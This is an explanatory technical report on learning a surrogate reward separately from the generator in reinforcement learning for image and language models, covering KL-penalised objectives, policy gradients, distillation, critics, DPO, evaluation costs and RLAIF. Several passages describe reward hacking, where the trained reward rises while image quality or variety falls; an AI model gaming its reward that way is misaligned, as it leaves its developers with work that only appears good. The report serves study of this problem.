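# Learning a surrogate reward separately from the generator in reinforcement learning for generative models

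## Training a generator to score well

A generative model learns from many examples to produce new ones, such as images, text, sound or video. Reinforcement learning is a later round of training, in which developers score the model's outputs and adjust its parameters to raise the scores. The score may come from a person, a program that counts the objects in a picture, or a neural network that imitates people's preferences. Some systems train the model on the score directly. In others, a second network, called the surrogate reward, first learns to predict the score, and the model then trains on those predictions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually uses this second design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) credits RLHF with a central role in language models such as InstructGPT. The design has recently spread to fast image generators,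 mainly for reasons related to calculus.

### The objective and its optimum

The generator is the model being trained, and $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ is the probability that it produces the sample $x$ given the prompt $c$, where $\theta$ is its parameters. For a language model, the prompt may be a question and the sample a response. For an image generator, the prompt is a caption, such as "a photo of four giraffes", and the sample is a picture. A reward $r(x,c)$ is a single number that scores a finished sample for its prompt. As *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on new examples with the old loss function, whereas reinforcement learning makes the reward itself the objective.

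Raising the average reward and nothing else tends to go wrong, because a generator that may move anywhere will sooner or later find samples that the scorer overrates. Most methods therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the generator as it stood before this round of training:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,c)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

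The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the generator's own samples. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the generator is penalized for moving away from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big),$$

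where $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this definition turns the objective, for a given prompt, into $\beta\log Z(c)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\theta$, and the second is largest when $p_\theta=p^*$. The best generator is thus the reference model with every sample reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Take two pictures that the reference model produces equally often and whose rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta=0.1$ the optimal generator prefers the better one by about 2.7 to 1, and at $\beta=0.01$ by about 22,000 to 1. A picture that the reference model never produces stays at probability zero, whatever its reward.

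The optimum is known but cannot be sampled from directly, because $Z(c)$ sums over every possible picture. The generator has to approach the optimum by gradient steps instead.

### Two ways of obtaining an update

A policy gradient rests on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big].$$

The generator produces a batch of samples, the scorer scores each one, and the update raises each sample's log-probability in proportion to its score. Implementations commonly subtract the average reward of several samples for the same prompt, so that samples scoring above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy without biasing it. The method needs only a value from the reward, but the generator must sample at random and have a log-probability that a program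 can compute.

Reward backpropagation treats the sample as a function of the random noise $z$ that went into it, $x=G_\theta(z,c)$, and applies the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial G_\theta(z,c)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x r(x,c)\Big].$$

Backpropagating through the reward requires its gradient $\nabla_x r$, which measures how the reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a 512 by 512 colour image, this gradient contains 786,432 numbers, whereas a policy gradient uses only one number, the reward itself. The extra information can help. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) reports that backpropagation outperformed reinforcement-learning methods on a variety of rewards. But many rewards have no useful gradient. A count of giraffes stays at three while the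 pixels shift and then jumps to four, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and a person's click on "like" has no derivative at all.

### Rewards from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a mark. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into rewards. It supposes that the probability of preferring $x^w$ to $x^l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

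$$P(x^w\succ x^l\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(x^w,c)-r(x^l,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of one gives 0.73, and a difference of two gives 0.88. Fitting a reward network $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, means minimising the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices, the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x^w,c)-r_\phi(x^l,c)\big)$ over all pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun illustrate the data with a question about the president of South Africa. One language model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator chose the second answer, and that choice is the only feedback the reward network receives from the pair.

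Comparisons determine only reward differences, since adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged. This is harmless for the objective above, because the constant also cancels out of $p^*$.

### Diffusion sampling and distillation

Most of the image generators in this report are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Training mixes a real image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to make $x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$, and the network learns to recover $x_0$. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly has the network estimate a cleaner version, then moves part of the way toward it. Flow matching is a closely related method that trains the network to predict the direction between image and noise, and its sampling also takes a series of network calls. The number of calls per image is called the NFE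 (number of function evaluations). Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model that appears repeatedly in the experiments, usually uses 80.

The long denoising chain affects both policy-gradient updates and backpropagation. The probability of a whole image is intractable, but when each denoising step adds a little Gaussian noise, the probability of each step is easy to compute. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore treats denoising as a sequence of decisions and weights the summed log-probability gradients of the steps by the reward of the final image. Flow-GRPO, a later policy-gradient method, adds noise to flow-matching samplers so that the same approach works for them. Backpropagation has to keep the whole chain in memory, and *ImageReFL* (2025) notes that most implementations pass the gradient only through the last steps.

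Distillation shortens the chain. A student network, the few-step generator, learns to produce in one to four calls what its teacher, the original diffusion model, produces in dozens. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, brought the time per image down from 2,590 to 90 milliseconds. They did not ask the student to reproduce the teacher's output for each particular noise input, or at least not mainly. They minimised the reverse KL divergence between the two distributions, "reverse" because the average runs over the student's samples:

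$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}})=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\big(s_{\text{fake}}(x)-s_{\text{real}}(x)\big)\Big].$$

Each $s$ is the gradient of a log-density, $\nabla_x\log p(x)$. Statisticians call this gradient the score, which is unrelated to a score for quality. A diffusion network provides it with almost no extra computation, because the direction that denoises an image is essentially the direction in which images become more probable. The teacher therefore provides $s_{\text{real}}$. There is no existing network for the student's own density, so Yin and colleagues train one, the "fake score" network, to denoise the student's latest samples. It starts as a copy of the teacher and keeps learning throughout, because the student's distribution keeps changing. Both networks take samples with noise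 added, which makes the two distributions overlap and the gradient well defined.

In a toy example with two clusters of data, following $s_{\text{real}}$ alone drove every sample to the nearest peak. Subtracting $s_{\text{fake}}$ spread the samples out, but only over one cluster, so the experimenters added a regression loss towards stored teacher outputs to recover the other.

The fake score models where the student's samples currently lie, and is not a reward. It is trained by denoising those samples, without any label for whether a picture has four giraffes. *$R_\text{dm}$* (2026) does recast distribution matching as a reward for distillation, but even then the fake score is only one part of the measure of closeness to the teacher. In reinforcement learning for few-step generators, the fake score and the teacher together supply the gradient of the KL penalty, with the teacher as the reference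 model. In *TDM-R1*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a fake score and a surrogate reward side by side, each with its own loss.

Shortening the sampling chain also removes most of the random steps that a policy gradient relies on. A typical four-call student estimates a clean image, adds fresh noise, and estimates again. Xiu and Li (2026), in *Reinforcing Few-Step Diffusion Models via Shadow Posterior Matching*, give the exact gradient of the expected reward for such a sampler. Calls followed by fresh noise can be trained using only reward values. The last call has no noise after it, so its output has no probability density. Its term in the gradient contains $\nabla_x r$, the derivative of the reward with respect to the image, which an object counter cannot provide.

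### The measures

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for. Its 553 prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, a count of two to four, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with a different colour each. An object detector finds the objects, and a separate image classifier names their colours. A picture passes only if everything is right, and the overall score is the average pass rate across the tasks. These verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit during training, so a picture with three giraffes instead of four earns 0.75.

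High GenEval scores now call for some caution. *EPIC* (2026) describes the benchmark as substantially saturated and reports an audit of 227 images that the original evaluator had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them met the prompt. The audit left out images that had passed, so it doesn't measure how often the evaluator passes images it should fail. Still, differences of a few points near the top of the scale may come from the evaluator's mistakes.

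Optical character recognition (OCR) accuracy is used as a reward when the prompt asks for specific words in the picture, such as on a sign. A program reads the text in the picture and counts the single-character edits $N_e$ needed to turn it into the requested text of length $N_{\text{ref}}$. The reward is $\max(1-N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\,0)$, which takes only discrete values because $N_e$ is a whole number. For example, one wrong letter in "OPEN" gives a reward of 0.75.

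Researchers check these task rewards against out-of-domain metrics, which are quality scores not used in training. They compute these metrics on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts. The table gives values for the teacher, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and for a four-call student before any reinforcement learning. The figures come from Luo and colleagues, except those in the last row, which Xiu and Li measured with a different student.

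| Measure | What it responds to | Teacher, 80 calls | Student, 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Objects, counts, positions, colours | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| OCR accuracy | Spelling of the requested text | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Aesthetic | Visual appeal, ignoring the prompt | 5.39 | 5.41 |
| DeQA | Distortion, damaged texture, other low-level flaws | 4.07 | 4.05 |
| ImageReward | Human preference, including fit to the prompt | 0.87 | 0.99 |
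| PickScore | Human choices between two images for one prompt | 22.34 | 22.36 |
| HPS v2.1 | Human preference | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The scores use very different scales, and a numerically small change can be substantial. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained directly on PickScore with a KL penalty, the model's PickScore on DrawBench rose from 22.34 to 23.53, so a change of 0.1 is about a twelfth of the gain from that entire run.

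The extra metrics are meant to catch reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while quality by other measures falls. Xiu and Li show this by varying the coefficient $\beta$ when training for text accuracy. With $\beta$ at 0.1, accuracy reached 0.96 and ImageReward 1.14. At 0.01, accuracy rose to 0.98 but ImageReward fell to −1.50. At 1, the images stayed good, with ImageReward at 1.16, but accuracy reached only 0.87.

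However, the metrics score each picture separately, so they can't detect a loss of variety across pictures. In the PickScore experiment without the KL penalty, Liu, Liu and colleagues found no loss of image quality, but different random seeds gave nearly the same picture. They suspect that PickScore overlaps with the metrics used to check it. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS are also networks fitted to human judgements, so a developer who trains on one of them is already using a learned predictor.

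A developer who wants a generator to draw the right number of giraffes or spell a sign correctly can train it directly on a score for that task, using an update that needs only the score's values. Alternatively, the developer can train a second network to predict the score, then train the generator on the prediction. The prediction has a gradient everywhere, but it is wrong for some outputs.

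## What a surrogate reward is and what decoupling means

A person who asks for "a photo of four giraffes" wants a good picture with four giraffes in it. Nobody can directly compute whether a picture meets that goal, but GenEval's object detector can count the giraffes in any finished picture, and a neural network can learn to predict the detector's result. The detector's result is the target reward, and the network's prediction is the surrogate reward. In RLHF, the goal is a helpful answer, the measurement is an annotator's choice between two answers, and the surrogate is the reward model that learns to predict such choices. The RLHF survey by Liu and colleagues treats the reward behind those choices as an unobserved (latent) quantity and calls the fitted model a surrogate objective.

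The detector may miscount the giraffes, and the network may mispredict the detector's output. Running the detector on more pictures helps only with the network's errors, because even a network that copied the detector perfectly would copy its mistakes.

### The definition

Let $r(x,c)$ be the target reward and $\tilde r_\phi(x,c)$ a network with parameters $\phi$. The network is a surrogate reward if it meets two conditions:

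1. Its parameters come from fitting measured values of $r$, or the rankings of samples that those values imply.
2. The generator's update uses $\tilde r_\phi$ in place of $r$. With $\phi$ held fixed, changing the measured rewards of the current samples would leave the update unchanged.

Decoupling means that the surrogate and the generator have separate parameters, $\phi$ and $\theta$, and separate losses. Neither definition requires differentiating the surrogate. RLHF usually feeds the reward model's values into a policy gradient, while the few-step image systems backpropagate through the surrogate.

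The same score can be a target or a surrogate, depending on its role. In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) present LaSRO, a method for one- and two-step generators. In one experiment, they aim to raise ImageReward scores. They treat ImageReward as a black box, ignoring its gradient, and fit a second network to its rankings. ImageReward is the target for that network, but it is also a surrogate for human preference. The network could therefore give a high score to an image that ImageReward would rate poorly, or correctly predict a high ImageReward score for an image that people don't prefer. Luo and colleagues also ignore the gradients of ImageReward and HPS when they use them as rewards for TDM-R1.

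The word "surrogate" has other uses in this literature. Some methods for diffusion models replace the intractable log-probability of an image with a tractable bound, which *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) calls a surrogate. These methods still use the measured reward.

### Critics, discriminators and implicit rewards

A critic predicts the final reward from an unfinished sample. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, build one from a copy of the diffusion model. It takes a partly denoised image, the timestep and the prompt, and learns by regression to predict the reward that the finished image will receive. In the simplest form of such a method, a denoising step $a$ taken from state $s$ contributes

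$$\big(R-V_\phi(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a\mid s)$$

to the gradient, where $R$ is the measured reward of the finished image and $V_\phi(s)$ is the critic's prediction. If the critic expected 0.6 and the image earned 1, the step gets a weight of 0.4. For any given state, $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ averages to zero over the possible steps, so subtracting a function of the state leaves the average gradient unchanged. A poor critic therefore makes the estimate noisier without changing its average direction. This guarantee weakens when an implementation replaces part of $R$ with the critic's own later predictions, as many versions of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update) do. An RLHF system that uses PPO often has both networks: a reward model that supplies $R$ and a value function that supplies $V$.

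A network trained as a critic can later serve as a surrogate reward. After training, Liang and colleagues reuse their critic to steer sampling, adding its gradient to the denoising direction so that the image moves toward higher predicted reward. The critic's prediction now takes the place of the reward, although the generator's parameters no longer change. VGG-Flow, a method that *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* reviews, uses a learned value function to train the generator itself, matching the change in the generator's denoising direction to the value function's gradient. The value function then works as a surrogate, even though its name suggests a critic.

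Jia and colleagues similarly compare LaSRO's surrogate to a Q-function, which predicts the present and future reward of an action. For a two-step generator, they set the weight on future reward to zero, so that each step's image is judged only by its own reward. The usual loss for learning a Q-function then becomes the squared difference between the predicted and measured reward, which is also a common way to fit a surrogate. LaSRO's loss is similar but not identical, because it fits rankings instead of values.

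An adversarial discriminator learns to distinguish generated samples from real ones, or a policy's behaviour from an expert's. Its output drives the generator's update, but its training labels record where a sample came from, not how good it is. The correct output for a given picture therefore changes as the generator improves. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the ideal discriminator outputs $p_{\text{real}}/(p_{\text{real}}+p_{\text{gen}})$, which is one half everywhere once the two distributions match. By contrast, the correct giraffe count for a picture is the same whichever model generated it. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example of adversarial training with no measured reward. The policy first copies an expert's demonstrations, the log-probability that this copy assigns to each action becomes the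 initial reward, and training then alternates between the policy and the reward.

An implicit reward is calculated from the generator itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses $\beta\log\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)/p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$ as the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts $\theta$ to fit the recorded choices. DPO is end-to-end because it has no separate reward model and a change in the recorded choices immediately changes the generator's update.

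A developer can still freeze a model trained in this way and use its log-ratio as a surrogate reward to score another generator's samples. Luo and colleagues do this in one of their comparisons, taking the reward from a diffusion model already trained with DGPO, a method that learns from preferences between groups of images. TDM-R1's own surrogate is also a log-ratio, but its parameters are separate from the generator's.

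| Learned quantity | What it learns from | What the generator's update uses |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate reward | Measured rewards of samples, or their rankings | The prediction, in place of the measured reward |
| Critic | Final rewards, paired with unfinished samples | The measured reward, with the prediction as a baseline |
| Discriminator | Labels for real and generated samples | The prediction, with no measured reward |
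| Implicit reward in DPO | Recorded preferences | The recorded preferences |

### Two losses and a stop-gradient

A minimal decoupled system needs one loss for each network. If the surrogate learns from rankings and the generator backpropagates through it, these are the Bradley–Terry loss and the KL-penalised objective, with the surrogate in place of the target reward:

$$L_{\text{surr}}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\tilde r_\phi(x^w,c)-\tilde r_\phi(x^l,c)\big)\Big],\qquad r(x^w,c)>r(x^l,c),$$

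$$L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tilde r_{\mathrm{sg}(\phi)}\big(G_\theta(z,c),c\big)\Big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, tells the program to treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and generate several samples with the current generator.
2. Measure the target reward of each finished sample and rank the samples.
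3. Treat the samples as fixed data and adjust $\phi$ to lower $L_{\text{surr}}$.
4. Treat $\phi$ as fixed and adjust $\theta$ to lower $L_{\text{gen}}$ on new samples.
5. Return to step 1, or repeat only step 4 if the surrogate is to stay frozen.

Without the stop-gradient in $L_{\text{gen}}$, training could lower the loss by changing the surrogate to score every generated picture higher, without improving the pictures. Step 3 similarly needs to keep the gradient of the surrogate loss from reaching the generator's parameters $\theta$. That loss falls when the gap between the preferred and rejected samples widens, so the generator would otherwise learn to make its bad samples more obviously bad.

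The stop-gradient keeps the surrogate's parameters fixed but still lets gradients flow from the surrogate's output back to its input. These gradients are necessary for training the generator by backpropagation through the surrogate.

### Degrees of separation

Standard RLHF separates reward learning from generator training most clearly in time. Developers collect comparisons, train the reward model, freeze it and then train the language model. They need no more annotations during the last stage, but the language model gradually starts to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

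Refitting the reward model at intervals addresses this drift. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the language model with the reward model fixed and updating the reward model with the language model fixed. The second update keeps the reward model able to distinguish between the new responses. Its feedback comes from the language model's own updates, which saves annotation. But if one of those updates made the responses worse, the reward model could learn to prefer the worse responses.

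The interval between surrogate updates can be as short as a few gradient steps. LaSRO first trains its surrogate alone, then alternates between training the generator and the surrogate. When the target is ImageReward, Jia and colleagues take one generator step for each surrogate step. They alternate ten generator steps with twenty surrogate steps for a score that checks whether objects have the requested attributes, and ten with fifty for a score based on automatic captions. *Cooper* (2025) updates a language model and its reward model in the same training step, and gives the reward model a reference answer to help it judge each response. Such frequent updates require a target reward that is easy to measure, such as an object detector's score, because a panel of annotators usually can't score every new batch.

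TDM-R1 also belongs here. Luo and colleagues write that the method "decouples" surrogate learning from generator learning, but they also call the training joint because each iteration updates both networks. The two are decoupled in their parameters and losses. In each iteration, the measured rewards sort the generated images into better and worse groups for the surrogate's loss, while the generator's loss contains only the surrogate. Because the surrogate updates first, a new measurement can affect the generator within the same iteration, but only through the surrogate's parameters $\phi$.

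Luo and colleagues also compare this loop to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator trains against a discriminator. The training schedule is similar, but here the generator produces both groups of images and the target reward sorts them, so the surrogate learns to recognise quality rather than to tell real images from generated ones.

The least decoupled methods use one model as both generator and evaluator. *OASES* (2026) trains a language model to search for information and evaluate its searches. At each intermediate point in a search, the model tries to answer the original question, and the reward for that point comes from comparing its answer with the known one. These rewards are measured, so the system has no surrogate. Sharing parameters keeps the evaluator adapted to the model's current searches, but every update meant to improve the search also changes the evaluator.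 DPO combines the roles more completely, because the generator's probabilities define the reward.

### A one-number example

Suppose that a generator outputs a single number, $x=\theta+z$, where $z$ is standard normal noise. The target reward is 1 if $x$ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. At $\theta=0$, 15.9% of samples exceed the threshold, so the expected reward is 0.159. Its slope is the height of the normal curve at the threshold:

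$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,P(\theta+z>1)\Big|_{\theta=0}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-1/2}=0.242.$$

Increasing $\theta$ would help, but backpropagating through the reward gives a zero gradient for every sample, because the reward is flat on both sides of the threshold. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) use a similar step function in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* and point out that the gradient estimate also has zero variance. A developer who looked only at the spread of the samples would think the estimate was perfectly reliable.

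The policy gradient avoids the problem. At $\theta=0$, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $z$, so each sample contributes $z$ if it exceeds the threshold and zero if it doesn't. The average is exactly 0.242. But 84% of the contributions are zero and the rest are above 1, so the standard deviation per sample is 0.58. Subtracting the expected reward from each measured reward reduces this to 0.49.

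Now replace the step with a logistic surrogate,

$$\tilde r(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-1)}},$$

where $k$ controls its steepness. Its slope is $k\,\tilde r(x)\big(1-\tilde r(x)\big)$, which is positive everywhere. At $k=4$, the slope is 1 at the threshold and 0.07 at $x=0$, so samples that miss the threshold still contribute something. The table compares the estimates.

| Estimate of the slope (true value 0.242) | Mean | Standard deviation per sample |
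|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the target reward | 0 | 0 |
| Policy gradient | 0.242 | 0.58 |
| Policy gradient, expected reward subtracted | 0.242 | 0.49 |
| Surrogate, $k=1$ | 0.178 | 0.06 |
| Surrogate, $k=4$ | 0.240 | 0.32 |
| Surrogate, $k=20$ | 0.242 | 0.86 |
| Surrogate, $k=100$ | 0.242 | 1.99 |

At $k=4$, the surrogate's average slope is about 1% too low, but its variance is less than a third of the plain policy gradient's. Averaging over more samples reduces the noise in both estimates but not the surrogate's bias, so the plain policy gradient eventually has the smaller mean squared error, but only with batches of more than about 40,000 samples. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares reward-based methods for diffusion and flow models by the bias and variance of their guidance and the computation it requires.

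A surrogate can also match the target too closely. At $k=100$, it is almost a step function again, with a negligible slope except within about 0.06 of the threshold. Only 3% of samples fall there, so a batch of 20 will more often than not contain none, and the estimated slope will be close to zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. The estimate is right on average, but a typical small batch gives a wrong answer with so little spread that it looks reliable. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same effect with a steep sigmoid. The effect seemed to matter little in their robot-control tasks, though, where controlling the variance at each time step gave strong results without any check for discontinuities.

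Choosing $k=4$ also makes fitting look easier than it would be. A logistic curve can separate these labels perfectly, so ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting would keep making it steeper unless the developer stopped early or penalised steepness. The comparison also leaves out the measured rewards needed to fit the surrogate, and assumes that the fit puts the threshold in the right place. If the surrogate put it at 1.5 instead of 1, its average slope at $k=4$ would be 0.142, or 41% too low, however many samples the generator drew.

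The surrogate is more useful when the output has many dimensions. Suppose the generator also outputs a second number, with its own mean and normal noise, that has no effect on the reward. The correct slope for that mean is zero. The policy gradient estimate is zero on average, but it has a standard deviation of 0.40 per sample, and each further irrelevant output adds the same amount of noise. A surrogate that has learned to give those outputs no weight avoids this noise, but a network fitted to a limited number of pictures will usually have small slopes in some irrelevant directions, and backpropagation will push the generator along them too.

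## What a separately trained reward model saves

The oldest reason for training a separate reward model is to reduce the number of rewards that have to be measured. Some rewards take a lot of work to measure. For example, a person has to watch a clip or read an answer, and a laboratory has to make a protein before testing it. Fitting the surrogate still requires some measured rewards.

### Learning from a few hundred comparisons

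*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used human choices to train policies, the programs that control a simulated robot or play an Atari video game. The policy takes the generator's place here. It may need thousands of hours of simulated experience, far more than people could score. Instead, contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. A reward network learned from their choices through the Bradley–Terry model, with a clip's reward defined as the sum of the rewards at each moment. The policy then trained on the network's predictions, which could be queried as often as needed, while the contractors continued to compare new clips.

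The experiment used 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. On the robot tasks, the policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, and on Qbert the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Each of these human-feedback results comes from a single run.

The method also taught behaviours for which nobody had written a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In a driving game, a policy learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons over 4 million frames of play, or about one per 3,000 frames. Christiano and colleagues estimate that the separate reward model cut the need for human feedback by about three orders of magnitude, which brought the cost of labels close to that of computing. By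 their estimate, 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for an Atari run costs about $25.

### Counting the evaluations

In recent image experiments by Xiu and Li, a program scores the policy's samples. Each of the 1,000 iterations draws 24 samples for each of 48 prompts, which makes 1,152 scored images per iteration and 1,152,000 per run. An object detector or text reader can score this many images. One person spending four seconds on each would need 1,280 hours, or 32 40-hour weeks, and every update would be delayed 77 minutes while that person labeled the images. Changing a training setting would mean starting the labeling again on new images.

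A simple cost comparison shows when a surrogate helps. Suppose that training uses the rewards of $N$ samples and that each measurement of the target costs $c$. Fitting the surrogate takes $n$ measured samples and a further cost $F$, and each use of the surrogate costs $s$. The totals, leaving aside the cost of generating the samples, are

$$C_{\text{direct}}=cN,\qquad C_{\text{surrogate}}=cn+F+sN.$$

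The surrogate saves money only if the measurements it avoids, which would cost $c(N-n)$, cost more than training and running it, $F+sN$. Christiano and colleagues measured far fewer samples than they used in training, so $n$ was far smaller than $N$. If the developer measures every training sample anyway, then $n=N$ and the surrogate adds $F+sN$ to the total cost.

LaSRO and TDM-R1 are close to this second case, because both keep measuring the target reward throughout generator training. Their surrogates provide gradients that the target lacks but don't reduce the number of evaluations. Xiu and Li ran TDM-R1 for the same 1,000 iterations as their own method, which has no surrogate. If people replaced the object detector in TDM-R1 on Xiu and Li's schedule, the 1,280 hours of labelling would be needed again.

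Language-model developers can keep $n$ small partly because they rarely train the reward model from scratch. As Liu and colleagues describe, they usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. If the rest of the network stayed fixed, fitting the reward would be a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' feature vectors, which have 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B. In practice, developers train the whole network, but the pretrained network already represents much of what distinguishes one answer from another.

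### Laboratory tests and limited feedback

A laboratory designing DNA or protein sequences can test many in one batch, but each round of testing takes so much work that a project may have only a few rounds. DyNA-PPO, a reinforcement-learning method from 2020, uses a learned model to get more training out of each round.

The documentation of flexs, a software library that includes a version of DyNA-PPO, describes a policy that builds a sequence one unit at a time and receives a reward only once the sequence is complete. In each round, the policy trains first on the measured rewards and then on the predictions of a fitted model. The software has separate settings for the number of sequences in a batch and the number of model queries allowed per batch. DyNA-PPO is only partly a surrogate method, because each laboratory result contributes directly to a policy update and also helps fit the model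 that supplies later rewards.

SEIKO, which Uehara and colleagues present in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), separates the two uses completely. Each round has three steps:

1. Generate samples with the current diffusion model and measure their rewards.
2. Fit the reward model to the measurements collected so far.
3. Fine-tune the diffusion model on the predicted reward plus a bonus that encourages exploration.

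The measured rewards are used only in the second step. The "optimistic" bonus favours samples outside the range the current model usually produces, where there may be good results not yet found. Without it, the generator would tend to stay near samples that the reward model already rates highly, and the next round of measurements would add little.

Every method in the experiments has the same total budget of $M$ measurements, which SEIKO divides among its rounds. Two of the four baselines use all their measurements on samples from the original diffusion model. One of these fits a reward model once and backpropagates through it, while the other uses the feedback to guide sampling. The remaining two baselines collect feedback during training in simpler ways, one of them with PPO. Uehara and colleagues report that SEIKO reached high rewards within the budget in a protein task that rewards fluorescence.

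*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* attributes SEIKO's efficiency to separating reward learning from fine-tuning and to the optimistic bonus. Standard online PPO has neither, so comparing it with SEIKO can't show how much each contributes.

*HERO* (2024) fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion with human feedback collected during training. It learns a representation of images from simple human judgements, turns it into a continuous reward, and uses that reward in a policy gradient. The paper reports needing a quarter as much feedback as its baseline. Some of the saving may come from another part of the method, which starts sampling from the noise that produced images people preferred.

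Developers with a limited budget must also choose what to measure. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that including long conversations in a dataset reduces the efficiency or quality of the feedback. One common strategy is to label the samples the reward model is least certain about. Christiano and colleagues did this by training three reward networks and choosing the pairs on which the networks' predictions disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

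### Distilling a judge or using its scores

A language model can replace the human annotator. Developers can have this "judge" compare pairs of answers and then train a reward model on its choices, which distils the judge into a second network. They can also skip the reward model and have the judge score every answer during training, in which case the judge's score is the target reward and the method has no surrogate.

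Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two, using "RLAIF" for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. For the distilled version, the judge gave a probability that each of two answers was better, and the reward model learned to match those probabilities. For the direct version, the judge rated one answer from 1 to 10. The reward was the average rating under the judge's own probabilities,

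$$s(x,c)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,c),$$

which they then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A judge that put 60% on a rating of 7 and 40% on 8 would give 7.4 before rescaling, so even a ten-point scale produced a nearly continuous reward.

The language model being trained was XS, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. Human evaluators compared its answers from before and after reinforcement learning.

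| Source of the reward | Judge | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to human choices | None | 73% | 64% |
| Reward model fitted to judge's choices | PaLM 2 L | 71% | 63% |
| Reward model fitted to judge's choices | PaLM 2 XS | 68% | Not tested |
| Judge's scores used directly | PaLM 2 XS | 74% | 66% |

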